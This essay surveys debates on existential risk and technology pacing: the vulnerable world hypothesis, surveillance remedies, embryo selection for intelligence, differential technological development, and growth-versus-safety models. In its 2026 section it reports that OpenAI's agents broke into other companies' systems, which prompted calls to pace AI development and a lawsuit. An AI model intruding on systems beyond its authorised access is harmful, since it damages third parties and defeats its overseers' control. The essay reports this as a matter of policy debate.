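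Published knowledge is harder to control than machines. Scientists who favour openness argue that it lets more people work on countermeasures, and that secrecy makes governments less accountable. The American magazine *The Progressive* used the argument about accountability in 1979 to justify publishing secrets about the hydrogen bomb.

Secrecy also fails easily when many people know the secret. If 20 laboratories discover the same dangerous fact, and each has an independent 5% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one publishes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). With 100 laboratories it is over 99%. Bostrom and two colleagues call a version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse". Even if nearly all the scientists correctly judge that publication would be a mistake, the most optimistic one can publish anyway.

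Attempts at censorship can also backfire. When scientists argued publicly over whether journals should print certain bird flu results, they drew more attention to the results. Controlling equipment therefore looks more promising than controlling information, if the dangerous work needs equipment that is hard to get.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had found that anybody could make an atomic bomb by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. A ban on physics would have made people wonder why it was banned, and no government could have collected all the glass and batteries. Bostrom considers it good luck that a bomb actually needs several kilograms of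 plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce.

Nick Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. People can draw a ball but can't put it back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

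Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

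Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world economic output of more than half for over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | What might make the world safe |
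|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Atomic bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops nearly every attempt |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors gain by using a devastating technology | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | A global authority that can restrain states |
| Type-2b | Very many people gain from actions that each do slight damage | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | Global agreements that states enforce |
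| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its careful users miss | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter | More caution before the first use |

An honest mistake is enough to cause a Type-0 disaster. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to release the energy of six million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because one form of lithium in the bomb contributed to the explosion, which they had assumed it would not.

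### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He rejects a halt to all technological development, which would itself be an existential catastrophe under his definition. A more modest policy, differential technological development, slows dangerous technologies and speeds up protective ones. This can buy time, but it gives no lasting protection if the defence is much harder to build than the weapon.

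The second remedy, changing people's motives, would achieve little against a Type-1 danger. Suppose that a million people would be willing to use some terrible weapon, and that devastating civilisation could take anywhere from one to a million attackers, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing people would prevent the disaster only if it would have taken more than 500,000 of them, which has a probability of about 5% (log₁₀ 2 ÷ 6). Bostrom similarly suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%.

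That leaves much better policing and much stronger global governance. Bostrom illustrates the first with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI programs monitor the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system could cover the whole world for $140 per person a year, less than 1% of global output. He chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how people could misuse such a system.

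If even one country refused to monitor its citizens, everyone could be exposed to a pandemic caused by a homemade pathogen. Bostrom therefore thinks some vulnerabilities would require a global authority as well as surveillance. That authority could be an international institution or a superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency.

A reliable surveillance system would take years to set up, but a blogger could explain how to misuse a new discovery within days of its publication. Governments that preferred to wait for a black ball to appear before building any of this could therefore be too late. Bostrom suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

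### The danger of a permanent tyranny

Bostrom admits that building such a system would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intended to use it that way. A despot could use it to find every opponent before they could organise. If the same regime controlled a world government, people would have no free country to escape to and no rival system to learn from.

He replies that engineers could design the system so that several independent groups had to approve each use and officials saw only the information they needed. He adds that a careful project in a calm period might prevent a more oppressive one that frightened governments would otherwise start in a crisis. Neither reply removes the danger, because a future government could change the rules or replace the people who enforce them.

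Another difference between the two dangers is that Bostrom's main version of the hypothesis concerns devastation from which humanity might recover, whereas a permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe. Suppose a black ball has a 50% chance of devastating civilisation this century, and one in 20 such disasters leads to extinction or permanent collapse. The existential risk is then 2.5%. A surveillance system that eliminated this danger but had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny would double the existential risk. The system might still save billions of lives, so the choice would depend on how much weight people give to the far future.

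The forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* goes further, denying that worldwide surveillance by states would help even if a black ball exists. There is some reason to agree, since states have built the most destructive weapons so far, and surveillance of citizens does not restrain the people who run it. Oppressive surveillance might also radicalise people and enlarge the apocalyptic residual. But these points do not show how else to stop thousands of people who could each destroy a city.

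Transhumanists have a further reason to worry, because many want to change their own bodies without asking permission. In 2017 the American biohacker Josiah Zayner injected himself with gene-editing material that he hoped would enlarge his muscles. Bostrom proposes discouraging amateur genetic engineering, for example by requiring licences. He asks whether benefits such as glow-in-the-dark house plants are worth spreading skills that people could use to make a weapon. A licence would be mild compared with a freedom tag, but it would still give officials control over experiments like Zayner's.

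### Competition and the loss of what people value

People's freedom to redesign themselves could also destroy what they hope to gain from it. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes two ways this could happen without a war, an accident or a tyrant.

In the first scenario, uploads buy standard software modules to replace parts of their own minds. An upload might start with a better module for arithmetic and go on to outsource planning, conversation and judgement. Each replacement would help its owner to compete. Eventually, only efficient programs that trade with one another might remain. Their society could be more productive and technically advanced than any before it, but no conscious person would be left to enjoy it.

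In the second, minds remain conscious but, like the hobbyists' rivals in Bostrom's 2002 paper, give up everything that does not help them earn or reproduce. The 2004 paper discusses why people evolved a love of music, humour and play. One theory is that these activities are hard to fake, so they advertise a person's abilities as a peacock's tail advertises health. If outside auditors could inspect a digital mind and certify its abilities, that mind would have less need to be charming or creative.

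Cheap copying would add to the pressure. If an emulated worker costs $1 an hour to run, employers can keep making copies until wages fall close to $1. The workers would then have almost nothing left after paying to stay in operation.

The workers might not be miserable. In a passage from *Superintelligence*, reprinted online as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), Bostrom warns readers not to assume that an emulation would feel as they would about constant work. Employers might choose to copy people who love their jobs. Robin Hanson, who has written at length about a world of competing emulations, thinks such a world would not necessarily be so bad. A review on Slate Star Codex Abridged disagrees, arguing that competition among minds that can edit themselves would remove love, family and art because none of them is the most productive use of resources.

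The review's conclusion depends on nearly unlimited competition and very precise control over minds, and nobody has tested whether either is possible. The first scenario also fails if intelligence of this kind cannot exist without consciousness. Still, the argument identifies a problem that individual freedom cannot solve, since each person could have a good reason to make the next change. Bostrom's remedy is again a singleton. It would have to exist before the most competitive minds became strong enough to prevent it, and it could become a tyranny for the same reasons as the authority running the Panopticon.

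### Attention

The two agendas compete for limited research money and talent even when people agree about values. A biologist who spends ten years on ageing has less time for pandemic defence. The Future of Humanity Institute largely gave up its work on enhancement when existential risk looked more urgent.

Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of getting his priorities wrong. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves an impersonal analysis to future work. Haggstrom fears that misaligned AI could destroy everything before that work appears, and says Bostrom must take responsibility for what he chooses to study first. Bostrom could fairly reply that he had spent two decades on the impersonal case, so the interests of the living were the neglected subject.

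This conflict is probably the mildest of the five. Someone who funds research on ageing because they want to live longer might not otherwise give the money to pandemic defence. The conflict matters most for people with rare skills, since few people can work on either problem.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is incomplete, the outcome of a dispute often depends on who has to prove their case. The strong form of the precautionary principle requires people who want to introduce a technology to show that it is safe. A weaker form appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

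The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance when every option is risky. A new treatment for ageing might harm people, so the principle forbids it. But banning it might also lead to deaths, and nobody can prove the ban is safe.

Max More proposed the reverse rule in *The Proactionary Principle*, after an Extropy Institute online summit in 2004. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. They should count the benefits that a restriction would prevent, and any restriction should be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm. Econlib (2007) praises More for applying the economic concept of opportunity cost, which treats progress that never happens as just as real a loss as visible damage.

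More also ranks threats, giving priority to immediate threats over distant ones, more certain threats over less certain ones, and irreversible harms over temporary ones. These rules work well for an ordinary industrial chemical, but they conflict when applied to extinction, which is uncertain and perhaps distant but completely irreversible. His ranking includes no rule for which consideration should then take priority.

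People's interests also affect which rule they prefer. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) observes that fossil fuel companies gain from acting early, while people who live near extraction sites gain from waiting until they know whether their water is safe. A company that sells advanced AI similarly gains from acting early, although its owners would also die in an extinction.

### The reversal test

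People may also oppose a change simply because they are used to the way things are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to detect this bias. If someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad, the test is to ask whether reducing it would be good. If they reject that too, they must believe the present amount is about as good as any nearby alternative, and they should explain why.

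Suppose a critic opposes a treatment that would raise the average healthy lifespan from 70 years to 90. Almost nobody thinks lowering it to 50 would be better, so the critic has to believe that the best lifespan happens to be close to the current one. LessWrong's *Reversal test* quotes Bostrom and Ord's reasoning that this would be a surprising coincidence, because only a few of the many possible values can be better than the values around them.

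The critic might reasonably answer that people have planned their pensions and careers around present lifespans, and a sudden change could disrupt those plans. Bostrom and Ord designed a second test for objections of this kind. They imagine a poison in the water supply that will slightly damage everybody's brain, and a safe gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to compensate. Many years later the poison disappears, so people are about to become cleverer than they have ever been. If nobody would then want to put the poison back, a dislike of change is not a good enough reason to reject greater intelligence.

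Both tests help to show whether more of something would be better, but not whether it is worth gambling to get it. Suppose an enhancement has a 90% chance of making each of the next 100 years 10% better, and a 10% chance of making them worthless. If people can notice a failure and undo it after one year, the expected gain is worth nine years (0.9 × 10) and the expected loss is only a tenth of a year. If they can't undo it, the expected loss is ten years (0.1 × 100), which is more than the expected gain. The reversal test gives the same result in both cases, because the enhancement is equally desirable. Bostrom and Ord accept that a preference for the status quo is sometimes justified, and an irreversible risk of losing everything is a good example.

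The test also applies to the pace of AI development. Someone who opposes both a slower and a faster pace should explain why the present one is right. Someone who wants AI to slow down is asking for a change, so the test gives no reason to suspect them of bias towards the status quo.

### The 2026 dispute over pacing AI

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, employees of several leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the statement asked Washington to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling how fast AI development becomes automated. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives also signed.

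The letter asks for the ability to slow AI down if necessary, rather than an immediate pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

Companies that agree on the danger may still race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory. Suppose two companies would each rather both slow down than both race, but each does best if it races while the other slows down, and worst if it slows down alone. Each gains by racing whatever its rival does, so both race. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said after the attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but a company that did so alone could lose its lead. Bostrom's 2019 paper gave a race to build superintelligence as a possible real-world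 example of a Type-2a vulnerability.

Building a brake on AI in advance would raise a milder form of the problem with keeping surveillance on standby. Inspectors would need to know what large data centres were doing, and a government could misuse its power over those centres. However, the inspectors would monitor a limited number of very large buildings rather than every person, as the Panopticon would.

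They would have more trouble with open-weight models. Anybody can download and run the trained parameters, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is on thousands of private computers. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a separate open letter supporting such models. Anthropic did not sign it and warned that people could misuse AI models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said that it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

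Amodei's emphasis shifted during the year. In a January essay, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Haggstrom regarded the essay as a case for acceleration. By June, Amodei was comparing political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree who takes all day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest.

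Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Neither company could carry out the other two proposals alone.

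Accelerationists want technology, and AI in particular, to advance as fast as possible. The investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is the best-known statement of this view. He argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". He also named existential risk and the precautionary principle among the ideas behind what he saw as a campaign against technology. His argument about preventable deaths is sound if AI carries no risk of catastrophe, but if it does, he has left out the deaths a catastrophe could cause.

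A better accelerationist argument is that a pause would slow down careful companies while reckless ones or authoritarian states caught up. Amodei had used a version of it himself in January. The argument is a serious objection to a pause by one company or country, but it is much weaker against an agreement that included the main rivals and that inspectors could verify.

The US government mostly favored speed. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for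 reporting incidents.

Congress offered no clear alternative. *AI Tech Brief* describes Democrats as divided between freezing new data centres and staying ahead of China, and says many senior members prefer to wait for the next Congress before proposing a law on frontier AI. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' conduct. A successful lawsuit might make OpenAI more careful, but it would not stop other companies from racing.

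## Whether enhancement and faster progress could lower the risk

Enhancement and faster progress could lower the risk, because smarter people might manage dangerous technology better and richer people might pay more to make it safe. Most disputes about delay assume instead that people must give up some safety to get either one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to stop the development of advanced AI altogether, but they also want researchers to find ways of making people more intelligent.

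### Choosing embryos for intelligence

Researchers have analysed one method of raising intelligence, embryo selection, in unusual detail. A cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read the DNA, and add up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. The parents then choose the embryo with the best prediction. Nobody edits any genes, so the couple could have had the same child anyway.

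Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated how much embryo selection could raise IQ, which has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points. They assumed that predictions would eventually capture genetic effects that account for half of the variation in IQ. About half of that genetic variation occurs between siblings, so the predictions for one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 15 × √(½ × ½), or 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 points compared with choosing one at random.

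The last column below repeats the calculation for a predictor that explains only 4.9% of the variation in IQ.

| Selection | Average gain, Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions | Average gain, weaker predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 points | 7.6 points |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | Less than 65 points | Not calculated |
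| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | Less than 130 points | Not calculated |

Having more embryos to choose from soon stops helping much. Going from ten to 100 adds only about seven points under the optimistic assumptions, and few couples get even ten usable embryos. The chosen embryo may also fail to produce a pregnancy. If so, the parents have to use their second or third choice.

Newer estimates are lower. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, used genetic data from 2016 and 2017 and put the upper limit at about nine IQ points for the best of ten embryos. A later blog post, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, puts it at about six, even with the best predictor that this kind of genetic study could produce. The figure in the table comes from the 4.9% accuracy that the post gives for an existing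 predictor. Earlier predictors looked more accurate partly because parents pass on a home environment as well as genes, which helps predict differences between families but not between siblings.

In 2025 two American firms, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, were already selling IQ predictions to IVF patients. Nucleus charged about $6,000 and Herasight up to $50,000. Herasight says its predictor is considerably more accurate than earlier ones, but almost none of the children are old enough for anyone to check the predictions. USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* reports that when researchers modelled a choice among ten embryos, the reduction in disease risk was in most cases very small and highly uncertain.

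A modest average gain could still matter for science if it produced many more people with exceptional ability. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. In a group with the same spread but an average 11.5 points higher, the share would be about one in 78. With a gain of 3.6 points, it would be about one in 350. If a tenth of all births used embryo selection, a generation would contain about 85% more such people with the larger gain, but only 11% more with the smaller one. IVF accounts for only about 3% of American births.

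### Whether smarter people would arrive in time

Shulman and Bostrom thought that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects over the next 50 years. They expected much more from combining it with a way to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. Scientists could then select the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again, without waiting for the embryos to grow into adults. This procedure, *iterated embryo selection*, would fit many generations of selection into a few years.

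Scientists have made eggs and sperm from stem cells in mice, but not yet safely in people. The larger figures in the table are hard to interpret because researchers estimate the genetic effects from people with ordinary combinations of genes, and those effects might not keep adding up in someone with thousands of favourable variants. IQ tests also cannot measure a person 100 points above the average.

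MIRI's *New Paper* (2014) took seriously the idea that enhancing human intelligence could improve the chances of safe AI. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the American group where Yudkowsky and Soares work. It thought iterated embryo selection might be the only method, apart from brain emulation, that could greatly change the odds, but it did not know whether the change would be for better or worse. Smarter people might be wiser about AI, but they might also build it sooner. MIRI suspected that capability research would gain more than safety research, because it is easier to divide among many people.

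Bostrom was more optimistic in *Superintelligence*. He argued that people can often make a technology work by trial and error, while controlling a superintelligence requires foreseeing problems they may get only one chance to solve. Greater intelligence should help more with foresight than with trial and error. This seems reasonable, but enhanced researchers would also have to work on safety. If AI companies hire most of them to make more powerful systems, this benefit could disappear.

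The bigger problem is timing. A child from an embryo chosen in late 2026 would be about 15 in 2042. Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by that year. The child might finish a doctorate in the mid-2050s. Iterated selection would not avoid this delay, because the resulting children would also have to grow up.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments must stop AI development first, and they hope that enhanced people could later solve problems that present researchers cannot. On their view, a halt of several decades would give enhancement time to work. Relying on enhancement is a much weaker plan for anyone who expects AI development to continue. Enhancing adults would be faster, but no existing drug, implant or gene therapy makes healthy adults much more intelligent.

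### Ability without moral concern

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that cognitive enhancement could make the world more dangerous. In a 2008 paper and their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they start from the claim that it is easier to harm people than to help them. Anyone with a car could kill several people by driving into a crowd, but few drivers will ever have a chance to save as many.

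Scientific progress increases people's power to do harm. A small number of states gained the ability to destroy civilisation in the 20th century, and Persson and Savulescu expect that biological weapons and other technologies could give it to far more people in the 21st. They think human moral psychology, which evolved in small groups, has not kept up with this power, because people still care most about those close to them and about the near future. Since a tiny minority of malicious people would be enough to cause a disaster, Persson and Savulescu conclude that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, meaning biological treatments that strengthen altruism and a sense of justice. If such treatments are far off, they see a reason to oppose further cognitive enhancement in the meantime.

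Suppose that one person in a million would destroy humanity if they could, and that cleverness doesn't affect this. If 10,000 people have the necessary skills, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them is willing, but if ten million people have them, some are almost certainly willing.

The same figures are a reason to doubt moral enhancement as a remedy. If it halved the proportion of willing people, the chance that at least one of the ten million was willing would still be over 99%. To bring that chance back to 1%, the treatment would have to cut the proportion a thousandfold, and the most dangerous people would be the least interested in taking it. Bostrom had the same doubt about changing people's motives in a vulnerable world.

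*moral enhancement wont work* (2014), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, adds that if people are as morally flawed as Persson and Savulescu believe, the officials who run an enhancement programme and set its aims will share those flaws. Enhancing the officials first would not help, since somebody unenhanced would have to choose their treatment.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises a political objection in *Better living through chemistry*. Savulescu and Persson had imagined a "God machine" that interferes with people's minds only when they are about to do something seriously wrong. Sparrow argues that people would be unfree even if the machine never interfered with them, because they would live under the power of whoever controlled it. He also expects governments or companies would be much more likely to misuse a technology for shaping behaviour than to use it well.

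The bioethicist John Harris objects to the delay because slower scientific progress would lead to more deaths. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, extend his point to moral enhancement. Nobody yet knows how to make people reliably more just, and finding out would require the kind of scientific progress that cognitive enhancement could speed up. Opposing cognitive enhancement might therefore delay the treatments that Persson and Savulescu consider most urgent.

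Persson and Savulescu are probably right that destruction is easier than protection, but this gives little reason to worry about embryo selection. A gain of a few IQ points among a small share of children born in the 2030s would hardly increase the number of people able to make a weapon, while cheaper laboratory equipment and AI could increase it much sooner. Their argument is stronger against an enhancement that made many adults far more capable within a few years.

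### State risks and step risks

If people cannot become wiser quickly enough, they may still be able to choose which dangers they face first. Bostrom distinguishes between state risks, which build up for as long as a condition lasts, and step risks, which people face once, when they go through a transition. Asteroids are a state risk, because humanity is exposed to them every year until someone can deflect them. Building the first superintelligence is a step risk, because the danger depends mainly on how well people have prepared rather than on how long the transition takes.

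Bostrom's best-known example is the order in which superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology arrive. In *Superintelligence*, he argues that a well-controlled superintelligence could almost eliminate natural risks by deploying countermeasures and could also help people manage nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would not help people manage superintelligence, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions if nanotechnology came first, but only one if superintelligence did.

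Suppose the transition to superintelligence carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe and nanotechnology carries 10%. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, so the total risk is 28%.

The second order would be better only if the extra time let people reduce the risk from superintelligence to below about 11%. Bostrom doubted that nanotechnology would help with this. It could produce much faster computers, which might let somebody build a powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it.

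The argument also depends on somebody being able and willing to control nanotechnology after a successful transition to superintelligence. If several rival states each had an obedient superintelligence, they might use these systems to build nanotechnological weapons faster.

It does not follow that superintelligence should come as soon as possible. In the example, the only alternative is another dangerous invention, but people could also use the time to prepare. Suppose a 50-year delay would lower the risk from superintelligence from 20% to 10%, while other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk with the delay is then about 14%, so waiting is safer. If the other dangers carry a 0.5% chance each year, the total rises to about 30%, and waiting is worse. The break-even point is about 0.24% a year.

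Bostrom thought these background dangers were low compared with the risk from AI, so he saw little reason to welcome faster computer hardware. *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on the book, records an objection based on the "Great Filter", the unknown obstacle that seems to stop life elsewhere from spreading visibly through space. If the obstacle is a catastrophe still ahead of humanity, a runaway superintelligence is a poor candidate because it would probably spread through space itself, and the other dangers would then seem larger. But the obstacle may equally lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of life, so the lack of visible life elsewhere is weak evidence about how long people can safely wait.

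### Differential technological development

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which extends this reasoning about order to technology in general. The goal is to make protective technologies arrive first, on the assumption that people will probably invent most useful technologies eventually.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg explains why he would rather speed up protection than rely on bans. He finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority can make and enforce the decision. For example, the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons has held fairly well, and interest in the weapons seems low. Restricting nuclear materials has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. But in the 1990s, the American government could not stop the spread of strong encryption, because anyone could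 copy the code.

None of the bans Sandberg examines was completely effective. He predicts that somebody will sooner or later develop any deadly technology that is cheap and easy to hide. But the order of inventions often depends on chance. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas after Europeans arrived.

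Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues made the idea more precise in *Differential technology development* (2022). In a summary of the preprint, they distinguish three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, as when carbon capture removes emissions from a coal power station. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, reduces the harm but leaves the danger as it is. A substitute provides a similar benefit with less risk, as when solar power replaces coal.

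Governments can use the policy only if they can foresee a technology's effects and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think that both are sometimes possible and that the policy can help even after a harmful technology has spread widely. Their main evidence is clean energy, which governments subsidised long after coal was in general use. In 2024 they published a peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, which uses a new name for the same approach.

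Clean energy is an easy case, though, because a solar panel does not help anyone burn coal. Some biological defences are nearly as easy to separate from the threat. Cities can test sewage for new viruses, and offices can filter their air, without teaching anyone to make a pathogen. These defences would also work against a virus nobody had predicted. But some researchers alter a virus to find out which changes make it more dangerous, so that they can prepare a vaccine, and this work may create the threat they want to prevent.

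The separation is harder still for AI. A program that finds flaws in software helps the software's owners repair them and intruders exploit them. Giving defenders the program a few months early could help, but only if they fix their systems before others have something similar. Methods that make AI systems follow instructions more reliably can reduce accidents, but they also make the systems more profitable, which attracts money for building more powerful ones.

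### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned a similar idea into a political programme. In a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*, he called it "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology but thinks its direction matters as well as its speed. He wants people to put more effort into technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as protection against airborne disease, secure software, and tools for checking whether information is true.

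Bostrom's policy leaves open who should be in charge, and his proposals for a vulnerable world include worldwide surveillance. Buterin distrusts any plan that gives a central authority so much power. An air filter protects people whether or not an official has correctly identified a terrorist, and it cannot easily be used to oppress them.

Defensive acceleration therefore suits people who fear both catastrophe and world government. It would not be enough if one attacker could overcome every available defence, as with Bostrom's hypothetical atomic bomb made from glass and metal. Superintelligence may be similar, since nobody knows how to defend against a much more intelligent opponent.

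Buterin recognises this problem. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he discussed creating the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Even a decentralised programme may therefore need a way to slow AI down, which would take some central coordination. More hopefully, he suggested that people could connect their brains to computers and eventually merge with AI, which would keep humans involved in the decisions. That would make a form of enhancement part of the defence, but AI has advanced much faster than brain implants.

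### Growth and safety spending

Most arguments for protective technology require somebody to choose the right inventions. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress in general could also make humanity safer. They begin with a world in which the annual risk depends only on how advanced technology is. If humanity will become safe at some higher level of technology, it should get there quickly, because every year on the way is dangerous.

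Suppose humanity must pass through a stage of development that carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. If the stage lasts the normal 100 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. If humanity develops twice as fast and gets through it in 50 years, the total risk is about 4.9%. If humanity stops developing and stays in that stage forever, catastrophe is practically certain eventually. If no level of technology is ever safe, catastrophe is also certain at any speed, so faster progress cannot lower the chance of long-term survival.

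This does not explain why advanced technology should become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning risky ways of producing things or paying for pandemic detection. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, then

consumption = A × x

annual risk = d × A^α × x^β,

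where d sets the general level of risk, α measures how much more dangerous technology makes the world, and β measures how well sacrifices reduce the danger. In the paper's main illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people spend all the gains on consumption, the risk doubles. If they keep consumption where it was and spend all the gains on safety, x falls to one half and the risk also halves (2 × ¼).

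A poor society has urgent uses for its money, so it accepts more risk in return for growth. As it grows richer, extra consumption adds less to people's lives and they have more to lose by dying, so the planner spends more on safety. The risk therefore rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Works in Progress' *Securing posterity*, which explains the idea for general readers, points out that people already sacrifice much more to prevent deaths than they did a century ago.

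In the illustration, technology grows at 2% a year, starting in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The risk of a human-made existential catastrophe is 0.1% a year today, rises for about another 25 years, and then declines. Humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe forever. If technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

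Even on these favourable assumptions, the dangerous period is long. The annual decline in risk eventually approaches 0.4%, and at that rate the risk takes more than 170 years to halve. This is much slower than the sudden fall to safety that produces the largest numbers in Bostrom's case for long delays.

In conference slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that concern for the short term can justify slower progress, because faster progress may raise the risk over the next few years. Under the model, people who care about the distant future should accept that risk if faster progress shortens the dangerous period, which reverses a common assumption about who should want to slow down. In a December 2025 revision, they conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high.

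*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses similar economic reasoning to support a different recommendation. It also predicts that richer societies will "pivot to safety", but treats this as a reason to give safety more weight than faster growth, other things being equal.

### When faster growth would not help

The favourable result holds only if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough. In the illustration, going from 4 to 8 units of consumption adds 0.29 units of well-being, and going from 8 to 16 adds 0.21. If each doubling added at least as much as the one before, the planner would keep accepting too much risk in return for growth, and a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

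Most economic estimates support the assumption for present consumption, but it may fail in the transhumanist scenarios. If resources that buy longer lives and greater mental capacities keep their value, as Bostrom suggested, a posthuman society could continue taking large risks to become even richer.

Safety measures must also be able to keep up with the danger. If β were no greater than α, people could avoid disaster only by letting consumption fall towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

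Governments must respond as well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policy improves on a fixed timetable, however fast technology advances. Suppose the annual risk equals A ÷ (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is the number of years from now. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the risk falls fast enough to leave a 13.5% chance of surviving forever. If A grows faster, like (1 + t)^1.5, the risk falls so slowly that the chance of surviving forever is zero.

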